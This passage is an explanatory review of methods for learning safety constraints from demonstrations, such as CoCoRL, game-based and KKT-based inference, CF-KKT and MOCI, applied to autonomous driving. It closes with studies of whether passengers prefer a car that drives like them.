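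*Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (2018), an earlier paper on constraint learning, did use human driving. It recorded people steering around a box and between trees in a driving simulator. They steered imperfectly, but the area the method marked as certainly unsafe still lay within the true obstacles plus a margin. Those constraints were fixed objects whose positions anyone can see, so they are easier to check than a following distance.

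As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a replication of the intersection test or applied CoCoRL to recorded traffic. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (2026) evaluates a newer approach in mazes and on simulated robots. It compares that approach with three existing methods, but not with CoCoRL, and only one of the three was designed to learn an explicit constraint. The methods tried on highway recordings mostly assume the driver's reward, so learning from human drivers whose rewards are unknown, as they are on real roads, remains largely untested.

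## One constraint from many tasks with known rewards

Like Scobee and Sastry, Kim and colleagues assume that if an expert avoids behaviour that would earn reward, that behaviour is probably forbidden. They add demonstrations from many tasks, all under the same constraint. Unlike CoCoRL, their method requires the reward for each task. It also requires a set of candidate constraints, F_c, that includes the true constraint, c*. The set might contain every possible speed limit, or every constraint that a particular neural network can represent.

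### A game between policies and constraints

Kim and colleagues treat the search as a game between two parts of the learning program, the policy player and the constraint player. With one task, the game runs as follows:

1. Start with any candidate constraint c.
2. The policy player finds the policy with the highest reward whose cost under c is no greater than the expert's.
3. The constraint player picks the candidate under which the policies found so far cost most, in total, compared with the expert's policy. A regularizing term discourages abrupt changes between rounds.
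4. Return to step 2 with the new constraint. After the last round, keep the constraint that does best on held-out data.

Step 2 is an ordinary constrained problem, which Kim and colleagues solve with a Lagrange multiplier λ ≥ 0, a price on cost. The program looks for the policy that maximises

G_r(π) − λ(J_c(π) − δ),

where δ is the permitted cost, and then adjusts the price with a step size η:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_c(π) − δ)).

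Suppose again that the quick road has a risk cost of 1 and the limit is 0.2, and that the quick road earns 0.95 more than the slow road. Let η be 0.5. At a price of 0 the best policy always takes the quick road, so the price rises to 0.4, then 0.8, then 1.2. The slow road is then better, so the price falls by 0.1 per round until it reaches 0.9, when the quick road is better again. From then on the program chooses the quick road in one round out of five. An equal mixture of the policies from many rounds comes close to using the quick road one time in five, which no single round's policy does. In their experiments, Kim and colleagues add terms to the price update that dampen these swings.

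Theorem 3.1 gives a guarantee for the whole game. Let T be the number of time steps in a trip. Let ε̄ be the constraint player's average regret per time step, meaning how much more it could have charged the policies, in hindsight, by keeping to the single best constraint. Then in at least one round, the best policy π under that round's constraint satisfies

G_r(π) ≥ G_r(π_E) and J_c*(π) ≤ J_c*(π_E) + ε̄T,

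where π_E is the expert's policy. The first part holds because the expert's own policy always qualifies in step 2, so the best qualifying policy earns at least as much. For the second part, suppose the policies broke the true constraint by much more than the expert did. The constraint player could then have charged them heavily by choosing c*, so its regret would be large. Standard algorithms drive the average regret towards zero as the rounds accumulate. With ε̄ = 0.01 and T = 1,000, the policy's cost exceeds the expert's by at most 10.

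The theorem does not identify which round's policy has the guarantee, and held-out data cannot show this directly because nobody can measure violations of an unknown constraint. However, the proof bounds the average over all rounds, so a car that picks one of the policies at random for each trip has the same guarantee, though only for the task it trained on. The expert need not be optimal, and she need not be safe either, since the theorem guarantees only that the learner will be about as safe as she is.

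### Two destinations

Suppose two drivers set out from the same town, one to the station and one to the hospital. School Street is closed to through traffic, which the learner does not know. It does know what each route is worth to each driver:

| Route | Reward, station trip | Reward, hospital trip |
|---|---|---|
| School Street | 10 | 10 |
| Ring road | 8 | 5 |
| Bridge Road | 6 | 8 |

The station driver takes the ring road and the hospital driver takes Bridge Road.

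If the learner sees only the station trip, the policy player first chooses School Street. The constraint player can then ban either School Street alone or both School Street and Bridge Road. The two bans penalise the policy equally and do not penalise the driver. Many training algorithms include an entropy bonus, which breaks the tie in favour of the larger ban. With School Street closed and β = 1, the policy still takes Bridge Road on 12 per cent of trips, so the constraint player gains by penalising those trips too. According to Kim and colleagues, a single task can lead in this way to a ban on everything the expert did not do.

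Kim and colleagues admit only constraints that every expert satisfies, so a single constraint must fit both trips. The hospital driver took Bridge Road and the station driver took the ring road, so neither road can be banned. Both drivers gave up 2 points to avoid School Street, so that ban remains. A car with a third destination can now use Bridge Road. Learning a constraint from each trip separately and enforcing both would be worse than using one trip, because the station trip's constraint would close Bridge Road and the hospital trip's would close the ring road, leaving no route.

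As with Scobee and Sastry's method, a wrong reward can lead this method to infer a false ban. If School Street is open but has speed bumps that both drivers dislike, and the assumed rewards leave out comfort, the method infers that the street is off limits. Adding drivers helps only if at least one of them does not mind the bumps.

### How many tasks are enough

Kim and colleagues give a condition for recovering the constraint exactly. It requires as many distinct expert policies as there are state-action pairs. Each policy must be optimal, and its driver must be one who would get more reward if the constraint were removed. No policy may be a mixture of the others. A map with 100 locations and four directions of travel has 400 state-action pairs, so it would take 400 such drivers.

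The condition, given in the paper's Lemma 3.2, cannot hold as stated. With two roads and one limit, there are two state-action pairs, so the lemma requires two different policies exactly at the limit. But only the policy that takes the quick road on a fifth of trips is exactly at the limit. More generally, the lemma uses differences between policies' costs, which don't change when the same amount is added to every cost. Demonstrations can still determine the boundary between safe and unsafe policies, and this takes somewhat fewer of them. In a discounted model of the map, 300 drivers at the limit would be enough, provided their policies are sufficiently varied.

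Either number is unrealistic, and Kim and colleagues consider exact recovery too strong a goal. Their Theorem 3.5 instead assumes that old and new tasks come from the same distribution. The number of tasks required grows with the logarithm of the number of candidate constraints and with 1/ε², where ε is the tolerated error per time step. On average over tasks, the learner then exceeds the experts' cost by at most ε̄T + 3εT and falls short of their reward by at most 2εT. Because these bounds apply only to the average, the car may drive unsafely to one destination if it drives more safely than the experts to others. Like the convergence theorem for CoCoRL, Theorem 3.5 does not cover a car that must go straight when the experts it learned from only turned.

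### Tests with a simulated robot

None of the experiments involves road driving. In the first two, a simulated four-legged robot earns reward for moving in one direction. The constraint caps the robot's speed at 0.75 in one experiment and keeps it on one side of a line in the other. The experts are policies trained under the true constraint, and they supply 20 recorded runs. The candidate constraints are linear functions of the robot's speed or position.

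After ten rounds, the learned line matched the true one to three decimal places, and the learned speed limit was off by 0.006. The robot earned more reward than the expert in both tests, by 72 points for the line and 47 for speed. Its total cost was 134 below the expert's in the line test but 22 above it in the speed test. These results average only three random seeds, and the candidate set was narrow, which made recovery fairly easy. When Kim and colleagues added random noise to the experts' actions, the method no longer recovered the constraint exactly, but the robot still earned more reward than the experts and was about as safe.

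The third experiment tests the value of multiple tasks. The robot has to cross a maze to one of ten goals, all in the rightmost column. It can pass through the walls, but each step inside one has a cost of 1. Kim and colleagues publish the true maze and four learned versions as grids of 100 cells, 36 of them walls. All four learned versions include every real wall, but they differ in how many they add:

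| Source of the constraint | False walls | Goals blocked, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| One task | 15 | 7 |
| Ten separate constraints, averaged | 16 | 6 |
| Ten separate constraints, all enforced | 33 | 10 |
| One constraint from ten tasks | 0 | 0 |

Learning one constraint from all ten tasks therefore works better than learning a separate constraint from each, even though the demonstrations are the same. The grids simplify the constraint, which is a neural network that gives a value for every point, and a threshold determines which cells count as walls. Kim and colleagues used the same ten goals for learning and testing, so they did not test whether the constraint helps with a new goal, though an accurate map should.

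### Does CoCoRL only replay its experts?

Kim and colleagues call CoCoRL elegant, but object that it makes the learner "simply replay previous expert behavior". They conclude that it cannot generalise meaningfully and may be far from optimal on a new task.

Taken literally, the objection is wrong, because a policy inside the hull doesn't have to copy any demonstrator. A car that spends a tenth of its time at a short gap and averages a speed of 0.6 is inside the triangle formed by Ana, Ben and Cem, even if it drives to a town that none of them visited. Lindner and colleagues also answer the objection with an experiment, in which a car that learned only from drivers who turned crossed the intersection efficiently.

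The maze is a harder case for CoCoRL. If the only feature is time spent inside walls, and no expert enters one, the hull permits every route that avoids the walls, whatever the goal. But computing that feature requires knowing where the walls are, which is what the learner is supposed to find out. If the features are instead the time spent in each of the 100 cells, the walls need not be known in advance, but the hull excludes a robot that stops at a goal where no expert stopped. The objection is therefore sound for constraints on places that nobody has marked in advance, but much weaker for constraints on a few well-chosen totals, such as time spent too close to the car ahead.

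By Corollary 1, any method that permits policies outside the hull must use additional information. Part of Kim and colleagues' advantage comes from their candidate set, which can encode the assumption that spending less time at a short gap never makes a policy less safe. CoCoRL can use that assumption too, without knowing anyone's reward.

Known rewards also provide evidence about whether a constraint kept a driver from earning more reward. Relying on that evidence can make the learner too permissive. Suppose the real speed limit is 0.8 and all the experts like 0.6 best. None of them gives up any reward, so the game gives no reason to impose a limit, and a passenger in a hurry may get a car that drives at 0.95. Theorem 3.5 does not cover her, because her reward does not come from the experts' distribution. With mean speed as a feature, CoCoRL would keep her at 0.6, which is slower than necessary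 but safe. For drivers recorded on a public road, whose rewards nobody knows, CoCoRL's excess caution seems easier to accept. Kim and colleagues' method suits a developer who assigned the tasks herself and so knows their rewards.

### Rewards known up to their weights

In *Learning Constraints from Locally-Optimal Demonstrations under Cost Function Uncertainty*, Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020) assume that the learner knows what kinds of things a demonstrator cares about but not how much. (The "cost" is what the demonstrator tries to minimise, the negative of the reward.) They use the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, which hold at the best solution of a constrained problem under standard technical assumptions. These conditions imply that if a small change to a demonstrated path would improve it, a constraint must be blocking the change.

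Consider the driver who always travels at 100 km/h. Suppose that her reward is γv, where v is her speed and γ is an unknown weight, and that she obeys an unknown limit v ≤ θ. The conditions are then

γ − λ = 0, λ ≥ 0, λ(100 − θ) = 0, and θ ≥ 100.

If the learner knows only that γ lies between 0.01 and 3, then λ must be positive, so the limit is exactly 100 no matter how much she likes speed. But if γ could also be zero, she might not care about speed, and the limit could be 100 or higher.

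Chou and colleagues keep every combination of weights and constraint that satisfies such conditions for all the demonstrations. They call a state safe if every remaining constraint permits it, unsafe if every remaining constraint forbids it, and unknown otherwise. They prove that the safe and unsafe labels are always correct if the family of constraints is correct and every demonstration is at least locally optimal, meaning that no small change would improve it. The guarantee does not hold for less careful demonstrators, although the labels still tended to be cautious in tests.

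In one of their examples, two demonstrators go around an obstacle. When the learner considered 20 unknown weights, all of which penalised longer paths, it recovered the obstacle completely. When it considered only two weights but allowed them to be negative, it learned nothing, because a demonstrator who enjoys detours would have taken the same path without the obstacle. For drivers, this means that a developer can leave the strength of a preference open and lose little, but leaving its direction open can make the constraint impossible to infer.

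In one experiment, Chou and colleagues recorded five human demonstrations in virtual reality for a robot arm that serves drinks. The method recovered 15 unknown constraint parameters well enough to classify all safe and unsafe states correctly. Some of the constraints kept the arm from approaching the customer too closely or with sweeping movements that could seem aggressive. In a car, such a rule might be considered a matter of style, but here it counts as a constraint because every demonstration had to obey it. The researchers assumed that the cost function was the length of the arm's path. In a second experiment, the cost weights were also unknown, within a range of 0.01 to 3, and the method had to find 23 constraint parameters, but the six demonstrations of a flying robot were computer-generated.

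The method also requires exact equations for how the robot moves, and nobody has such equations for surrounding traffic. It fits one set of weights to all the demonstrations, so it does not directly cover drivers with different priorities.

### Simulated alternatives in place of unsafe data

*Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, published in October 2026 with Chou as a co-author, removes the need for exact equations but goes back to a known reward. The reward must also be differentiable, so that the learner can compute how it responds to small changes. The method, Counterfactual KKT (CF-KKT), represents the constraint as a neural network and trains it in three steps:

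1. Fit a model of the dynamics to the experts' recorded movements.
2. Train the constraint network to permit what the experts did and to satisfy an approximate version of the KKT conditions along their paths.
3. Take short stretches of the recordings, vary the actions at random, and use the model to predict what would have followed. If an alternative earns more than the expert did, including an estimate of later rewards, train the network to treat it as unsafe.

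The third step repeats Kim and colleagues' inference, but the alternatives exist only in the model, so no robot has to try them. If the expert is globally optimal and the predictions are exact, any alternative that earns more reward than the expert must break the constraint. In practice the predictions are not exact, but 92 to 100 per cent of the selected alternatives, depending on the task, contained a real violation.

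The main tests use five simulated robots. The comparison method, ICSDICE, learns from the same expert data plus 200,000 recorded steps by policies that may break the constraint. The table gives the number of steps out of 1,000 that violate the constraint, averaged over ten random seeds. The last column gives results when a neural network trained on the true reward's values replaces the reward formula.

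| Robot and constraint | ICSDICE | CF-KKT | CF-KKT, learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, forward speed | 87.5 | 2.8 | 7.1 |
| Ant, joint speeds | 82.3 | 15.3 | 89.4 |
| Hopper, foot angle | 110.6 | 17.6 | 65.1 |
| Cheetah, position | 83.0 | 54.3 | 133.5 |
| Walker, forward speed | 170.1 | 74.3 | 138.0 |

With the exact reward, CF-KKT reduced violations by 35 to 97 per cent, sometimes with a lower return. The results varied widely between seeds, and the walker still broke its constraint in about 7 per cent of steps. The claim to need no unsafe data applies only to learning the constraint, because the policies in these tests then trained on the 200,000 additional steps, minus those the learned constraint rejected.

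Both sources of evidence were necessary. A network trained only on the simulated alternatives rejected all the additional steps, while one trained only on the experts' paths permitted too many of them in four of the five tasks.

The learned reward made violations more frequent on every robot, and on two of them CF-KKT then did worse than ICSDICE. A network can predict a reward's value well but predict poorly how the reward changes when the robot moves slightly, and the KKT conditions depend on those changes. Training the network to match the changes too reduced violations on all five robots, but it requires the true reward's derivatives. Even training on values alone requires examples of the true reward's values. A traffic recording contains neither, because it shows what a driver did but not how much she liked it.

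## Sorting unlabelled drivers by preference while inferring shared constraints

When drivers' preferences are unknown, a learner can try to estimate them together with the constraints. Shah and colleagues do this with Multi-Objective Constraint Inference (MOCI), an algorithm they published in May 2026. Their motivating example is city traffic, where some drivers are cautious, some are aggressive, and some take a longer route for the scenery, but all face the same speed limits and lane boundaries. MOCI takes a collection of drives that aren't labelled by driver type, sorts them by preference, and looks for constraints that every type obeys.

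### Sorting drives by intention

The sorting method goes back to Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues (2011), in *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions*. One person drove Abbeel and Ng's highway simulator in four roles. "Safe" avoided collisions and stayed on the road, while "Student" avoided collisions but did not mind leaving the road. "Demolition" and "Nasty" both hit every car they could, but only Nasty was willing to leave the road. The learner grouped the unlabelled drives, inferred a reward for each group, and then received a new drive by Student. It satisfied Student's preferences better when it used the groups than when it learned from the new drive alone, or from all the drives as if they shared one intention.

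Some drives fit more than one type of driver. In a test on a small grid, one expert avoided puddles and another ignored them, and the algorithm gave one path from the expert who ignored puddles a 30 per cent chance of belonging to the other. When the type is uncertain, Babeş-Vroman and colleagues average the types' rewards, weighted by these probabilities. In a car this could be dangerous. Suppose a passenger has a 0.7 probability of being the Student type and 0.3 of being the Demolition type, and a collision is worth −1 to Student and +3 to Demolition. The average is +0.2, so the car would seek collisions. A constraint separate from the rewards would prevent this, but their model has none.

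### How MOCI adds shared constraints

MOCI uses Scobee and Sastry's maximum-entropy likelihood but does not assume that the reward is known. For drivers of type k, the reward of a drive ξ is w_k · f(ξ), where f(ξ) is the drive's feature total and the weights w_k are unknown. Given the set C of forbidden states, the likelihood of the drive for that type is P(ξ | C, w_k).

Let p_k be the estimated share of drives that come from type k. The probability that a particular drive belongs to type k is then

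q_k(ξ) = p_k P(ξ | C, w_k) / Σⱼ pⱼ P(ξ | C, wⱼ).

The algorithm alternates between sorting the drives and improving its estimates, a procedure known as expectation-maximisation:

1. Start with no bans, equal shares and random weights.
2. Compute q_k(ξ) for every drive and type.
3. Set each type's share to the average of its membership probabilities. Then move its weights in the direction Σ q_k(ξ) (f(ξ) − E[f]), where the sum runs over all drives and E[f] is the feature total that the model expects from that type.
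4. Among the states that no drive visits, ban the one that raises the likelihood of all the drives most. Repeat until the gain falls to a set threshold.
5. Return to step 2 until the likelihood settles.

Suppose drivers can travel at 80, 100, 120 or 140 km/h. Each step up in speed is worth −1 to the calm type and +1 to the hurried type, and the two types are equally common. Under the model, a calm driver chooses 100 km/h on 23.7 per cent of trips and a hurried driver on 8.7 per cent. A recorded trip at 100 km/h therefore came from a calm driver with probability 0.237/(0.237 + 0.087) = 0.73.

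This trip's speed is one step above the slowest, while in the model the calm type averages 0.51 steps above the slowest and the hurried type averages 2.49. The trip therefore raises the calm type's weight on speed by 0.73 × 0.49 = 0.36 and lowers the hurried type's by 0.27 × 1.49 = 0.40, before multiplying by the learning rate.

If no one in the recordings drives at 140, MOCI may wrongly ban that speed, which can also put drives in the wrong group. With the ban, the probability of choosing 100 becomes 24.5 per cent for both types, so the trip's probability of belonging to the calm type falls from 0.73 to 0.50.

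Shah and colleagues describe a state as forbidden only if banning it raises the likelihood for every type of driver. This offers less protection than it might seem to, because banning an unvisited state raises Scobee and Sastry's likelihood whatever the weights. In the example, the ban raises the log-likelihood per trip by 1.03 for a hurried driver and by only 0.03 for a calm one. Having several types does offer protection because a state is no longer a candidate for a ban once any driver visits it.

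### Twenty paths across a grid

Shah and colleagues demonstrated their method mainly on a 6 × 6 grid and used no driving data. The grid has normal ground, grass, rocks and water, and the water cells are forbidden. Two types of simulated agent travel from the top left corner to the bottom right, one preferring grass and the other rocks. The researchers shuffled together ten paths from each type, without labels.

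MOCI recovered a strong positive weight on grass for one type and on rocks for the other, and it marked the water cells as forbidden. It also marked several harmless cells that neither type had visited, including one near the top right corner. In further tests, the rate of such errors fell with more paths and rose slightly when the grid grew but the number of paths stayed at 20.

Both types also received a negative weight on water, which Shah and colleagues interpret as an aversion. The paths are not evidence of an aversion, because the simulation made water impossible to enter, so even a traveller who loved water would have stayed out of it. The weight falls at first because the model predicts some visits to water and the paths contain none. Once MOCI has banned every water cell, the model predicts none either, and the weight stops changing. Its final value therefore depends on the random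 starting value and on how many updates came before the bans.

When reward and constraint are both unknown, as for the water cells, a learner's conclusions depend on which rewards it considers. Suppose hurried drivers always choose 120, and the reward must rise or fall by the same amount with each step in speed. The best-fitting weight still predicts 140 on 42 per cent of trips, so a ban on 140 raises the log-likelihood by 0.55 per trip. If each speed has its own weight, a very low weight on 140 explains the same trips, and adding a ban barely raises the log-likelihood. In MOCI's grid, water has its own weight, so either a low weight or a constraint could explain why drivers avoid it.

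In a comparison on a 5 × 5 grid, MOCI's mean squared error in the constraints was 0.027, against 0.25 and 0.36 for two earlier methods. Those methods assume a single known reward, which cannot describe both types. However, an additional test suggests that sorting the paths contributed little to MOCI's advantage. The researchers ran MOCI on 50 random datasets containing both types, once with two types allowed and once with only one:

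| Average over 50 datasets | One type | Two types |
|---|---|---|
| Marked cells that were really forbidden | 85.7% | 86.9% |
| Forbidden cells that MOCI marked | 93.5% | 95.5% |
| Free cells that MOCI marked by mistake | 2.2% | 2.1% |
| Mean squared error | 0.027 | 0.023 |

The differences are small compared with the variation between datasets. Two types fit the paths significantly better, according to Shah and colleagues, but made each path only about 3 per cent more probable. Both types had the same start and goal, so one compromise reward was probably good enough for finding the water. Sorting might matter more for drivers with different destinations.

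MOCI would also handle speed limits poorly, though they motivated the method. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that it can learn only hard constraints, not limits that drivers generally respect but occasionally break.

### How many types, and types of what?

The developer has to choose the number of types in advance. With too few, the algorithm merges different preferences into one distorted reward. Too many may be less harmful. In the puddle test, Babeş-Vroman and colleagues allowed five types for two experts and got two distinct policies and three duplicates. Shah and colleagues suggest estimating the number with a Dirichlet process, a statistical model that can add types as needed to fit the data. Choi and Kim had already combined this model with IRL in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions* (2012).

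Drivers can also differ in consistency. Zhu, Fang and Zheng (2026), in *TRAIL-IRL*, point out that two people with the same preferences may take different paths because one chooses more erratically. Their model estimates a set of rewards and a set of temperatures but does not infer constraints. A higher temperature means more random choices, and any reward can occur with any temperature. They prove that sufficiently long recordings can identify both sets under certain conditions, including a known environment and a fixed scale for the rewards. They tested the model on 140 migration records from 79 white storks, and it selected four kinds of preference and three levels of randomness.

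If a driver never takes an unattractive option, that is stronger evidence of a constraint when the driver is erratic, because a consistent driver would hardly ever take it anyway. Suppose two streets are open, one is better by one point, and a driver always takes the better one. In a model with a temperature of 1, she would take the worse street on 27 per cent of trips, so banning it raises the log-likelihood by 0.31 per trip. At a temperature of 0.2, she would take it on only 0.7 per cent of trips, and the gain is 0.007. With the threshold of 0.05 that Shah and colleagues used in their 50-dataset test, a learner that overestimates her randomness would wrongly ban the worse street. MOCI can represent consistency through the size of a type's weights, but if it groups erratic and consistent drivers together, they must share the same weights.

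### Different constraints instead of different preferences

Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Modal Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning from a Mixture of Demonstrations*, assume the opposite, that all demonstrators have the same reward and each type has its own constraints. Their example is that trucks and cars need different following distances, and applying one vehicle's distance to the other could cause serious accidents. Vehicle labels in traffic data may be missing or unreliable, so the algorithm has to find the types itself. It estimates how often each type visits each state and takes each action there, then assigns every drive to the type under which its steps are most probable. It then infers a constraint for each type, trains a policy to match, and repeats.

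The main tests used grids and four simulated robots, each in two versions that had to stay in different areas. The learned policies never broke their constraints for two of the robots, but broke them in 25 to 55 per cent of runs for the other two, depending on the robot and version. A preliminary test used an environment built from highD, with one group of demonstrations that kept at least 20 metres from other cars and another that kept at least 40. The policies learned for the 20-metre group stayed above 20 metres, and those for the 40-metre group mostly stayed above 40.

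This shows that the algorithm can separate groups that behave differently, but it doesn't show why they differ. Qiao and colleagues base the sorting on a theorem that each policy has a unique pattern of state and action frequencies. This holds whether the policy comes from a preference or a constraint. MOCI could explain the same two groups by a shared limit of 20 metres and the second group's dislike of short gaps.

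The choice between these explanations affects what a vehicle is allowed to do. If the second group consists of heavily loaded trucks, MOCI's explanation could allow a truck to follow at 20 metres when its driver is in a hurry. If it consists of nervous car drivers, the approach of Qiao and colleagues would make their caution a safety limit that no passenger could relax.

### What could tell a preference from a constraint

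Suppose a driver is never recorded following at less than 40 metres. She may be under a constraint, or she may dislike shorter gaps by five points. If she has only the dislike, and nothing else favours either choice, the maximum-entropy model predicts that she would still take a short gap on 0.7 per cent of trips. There would then be a 51 per cent chance of seeing no short gaps in 100 trips, so 100 trips are barely enough to distinguish the two explanations. A thousand trips would be enough, but a dislike of ten points would require tens of thousands.

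Changing the rewards is more efficient. Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, confirm that a new reward can offset a learned penalty for unsafe behaviour. This effect can be used to test whether a driver merely dislikes short gaps or treats them as off limits. If the driver is late for a train and a short gap is now worth six extra points, a driver with a dislike of five points should take it on 73 per cent of trips. If dislike were the only reason, the probability that she would still keep 40 metres on all five of five such trips is only about 0.001.

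Economists have a similar problem when they observe what people choose but not which options were available to them. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* describes two extremes, one in which choices reveal preferences and one in which they depend entirely on the available options and reveal nothing about preferences. According to *Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences* (2019), one way to separate preferences from available options is to find one factor that affects the options but not preferences, and another that affects preferences but not the options. On a road, raising the speed limit from 100 to 120 changes what is permitted. A driver held back by the old limit should speed up, while one who likes driving at 100 should not. Leaving late changes what a driver wants but not the limit.

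Repeated observations can also help. *Identification and Estimation of Discrete Choice Models with Unobserved Choice Sets* (2019) proves that three choices by the same person can be enough to recover how both available options and preferences are distributed across the population. The choices must be independent given the person's available options and observed characteristics. Driving style probably violates this condition, because a lasting taste for calm driving would link all three choices, and researchers using the method would mistake that link for an effect of the driver's available options. Three drives per person would therefore not be enough unless the researchers could also measure or change what the driver wanted.

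If preferences and constraints always change together, as when the drivers of loaded trucks are also the ones with no reason to hurry, more data of the same kind cannot show which of the two explains their behaviour. Nor can it distinguish a constraint from a dislike so strong that nothing in the recordings could outweigh it. The variety of types in MOCI provides some evidence, since people who otherwise want different things may all avoid a place because it is forbidden. But they may also all avoid it because they dislike it, as most drivers dislike potholes.

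Constraints can also hide preferences. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that rewards become harder to identify when a demonstrator is at a limit. If a driver is already doing something as much as a constraint allows, wanting it more does not change her behaviour. For example, a driver who wants to go slightly faster than the limit may look identical to one who wants to go much faster.

### What estimated preferences are good for

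CoCoRL infers a safe set without estimating preferences, but it needs an evaluation reward before the car can drive. Sorting drives by intention can help supply one, as when Babeş-Vroman and colleagues used a short drive to recognise the Student driver type. Estimated preferences can also keep a learner from being too strict. If an unvisited street was unattractive to every type of driver, its absence from the recordings is weak evidence of a ban, and MOCI can leave it open. CoCoRL would exclude the street if time spent there were one of the features it uses.

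However, MOCI has no safety guarantee. In the test on 50 datasets, it permitted about one in 22 forbidden cells even with the correct number of types. It also requires a model of how actions change the state, which CoCoRL does not need to build its hull.

CoCoRL estimates each policy's averages from several drives known to come from that policy. A developer with unlabelled recordings could let an algorithm sort them and treat each group as one demonstrator, but this can be unsafe when the constraint is cumulative. Suppose Ben spends 10 per cent of his time at a short gap on half of his trips and 30 per cent on the other half. His average is 20 per cent, exactly at the limit. An algorithm that sorts by behaviour may put his closer drives into an aggressive type with an average of 30 per cent, and the hull would then include driving that breaks the limit. Grouping drives without regard to how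 they went, for example by date, would avoid this bias because an average of safe policies is itself safe, but it would also blur the differences between drivers and make the hull smaller.

A developer who has drives grouped by driver can use CoCoRL to infer the safe set and use estimated preferences only to choose a policy within it. A mistake about a passenger's preferences would then give her a ride she likes less, but it would not enlarge the inferred safe set.

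## Whether people want a car that drives as they do

A recorded drive is evidence of how someone drives, but as a passenger she may want the car to drive differently. In *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018) tested this by having people ride in a simulated car that replayed their own driving. The participants were not told that the driving was theirs.

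### Fifteen people and a replay of their own driving

The participants were 15 students, 12 of them aged 18 to 24. Each sat at a steering wheel and pedals in front of a projection screen and drove a 9.6-mile track containing 14 driving tasks. They later returned as passengers for six of these tasks, which Basu and colleagues had combined into four. They rode through each of the four in four styles: aggressive, defensive, their own, and another participant's. The researchers changed the scenery, reordered the tasks and smoothed out some of the sideways wobble to keep people from recognising their own drives.

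The passengers rated each ride for comfort, safety, everyday use and similarity to their own driving. The researchers gave each style a defensiveness score, an average of normalised measurements such as the distance to the car ahead and the speed in turns. Thirteen participants had overall scores between those of the aggressive and the defensive car.

On average, participants preferred a significantly more defensive style than their own (p = 0.012). Depending on the task, 80 to 93 per cent preferred the style they believed was closest to theirs, but 46 to 67 per cent misidentified their own style. This was somewhat better than chance, since picking one of the four styles at random would be wrong 75 per cent of the time. During a replay of their own drive, one participant remarked that the car had left a lot of room, "more than I would have probably". The defensiveness of the preferred style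 correlated at 0.86 with that of the style participants believed was theirs, but the defensiveness of that believed style correlated at only 0.40 with that of their actual style.

The average preference for caution did not hold for every participant or task. Six of the 15 participants never preferred another style to their own. The difference between participants' preferred style and their own was significant in only two of the four tasks, a lane change with another car approaching fast and a left turn after a stop light. In another lane-change task, the average choice was more aggressive than the participants' own driving, because several had driven more defensively than the "defensive" car but still preferred that car. The overall test treats about 60 choices from 15 people as independent, so the p-value probably overstates the evidence. Basu and colleagues note that the simulator did not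 move and that participants could choose only from a few options, which may not have included the style they wanted.

### Passengers who set the style themselves

*Empirical Validation of Human-Centered Driving Style Parameterization in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Shah, Weber and Luedtke, 2026) avoids two of these limitations. The simulator was a car cabin on a moving platform, and the 14 participants adjusted the automated car's driving style on a screen. Compared with how the participants themselves had driven on the motorway, the automated rides were slower and smoother, kept closer to the centre of the lane and left a longer time gap to the car ahead.

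The steadier lane-keeping does not reflect what people chose, because software can hold a lane more steadily than a person whatever the settings, and participants could not make it less steady. The longer gap is better evidence, since participants could adjust following distance. Shah, Weber and Luedtke also report that preferred styles were often "inversely related" to manual ones. They base this on a measure of whether two sets of standardised scores point in the same direction, which was mostly negative. But if they standardised both conditions together, a general shift towards calmer driving would produce negative values even if the fastest drivers still chose the fastest rides.

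Participants in other experiments also responded better to calm driving. In *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences* (2024), participants often failed to identify their own style and rated it significantly lower than a passive one. In *Facial Emotion Recognition does not detect feeling unsafe in automated driving* (2025), a pedestrian made no significant difference to passengers' comfort when the car drove calmly, but caused the most severe discomfort when it drove dynamically. Some passengers said timely braking for the pedestrian had increased their trust. People thus prefer calm driving partly because it feels safer, even when every available ride stays within the true safety limits.

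Similarity to one's own driving does have some appeal. In *User comfort and naturalness of automated driving* (2025), Peng, Wei and colleagues had 24 people ride through 24 sections of a simulated British road in three automated styles and drive the same route themselves. Passengers were more comfortable when the car's speed, heading and jerk in the direction of travel were closer to their own, but less comfortable when its sideways jerk was closer. The study's six measures of similarity together explained only 4 per cent of the variation in comfort. They also do not distinguish a car that drives 10 km/h slower than its passenger would from one that drives 10 km/h faster, so the result is compatible with a preference for slightly slower driving. The route involved no interactions with other road users, so the experiment cannot show what following distance people want.

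Trust in artificial intelligence may also affect how people want a car to drive. *Do Passengers Want Self-driving Cars to Behave More or Less Like Them?*, Florida Atlantic University's summary of its own survey, reports that most people preferred a less aggressive version of their own driving, but those who trusted artificial intelligence expected a car to drive much as they did. Since people often misjudge how they drive, some who ask for a car "like me" may be asking for one that drives more calmly than they do. Some older drivers, however, are more comfortable in a car that drives faster than they do.

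### Learning the ride and keeping the limits

Recent personalised systems often treat the user's own style as the target. *STAGE* trains a car by imitation and then places the user on a continuous scale of styles, on the assumption that people expect a car to match their habits. *Driving Like Yourself* (2026) provides a dataset and a benchmark for reproducing individual drivers. A car could do well on such a benchmark even if its owner would prefer a calmer ride. *MAVERIC* (2023) takes the findings of Basu and colleagues into account by adjusting the car's style relative to the user's own, so that a passenger can choose a milder version of her own driving.

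Another approach is to ask the passenger. Theiner, Hirt and colleagues (2025), in *Exploiting Prior Knowledge in Preferential Learning of Individualized Autonomous Vehicle Driving Styles*, use a planner that minimises an adjustable cost while fixed constraints enforce safety and physical limits. The passenger experiences two settings of the cost and says which she prefers, and a statistical model uses her answers to choose the next two. If g is the model's estimate of how much she likes a setting, it assumes that she prefers a to b with probability

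Φ((g(a) − g(b)) / (√2 σ)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and σ measures how erratic her answers are.

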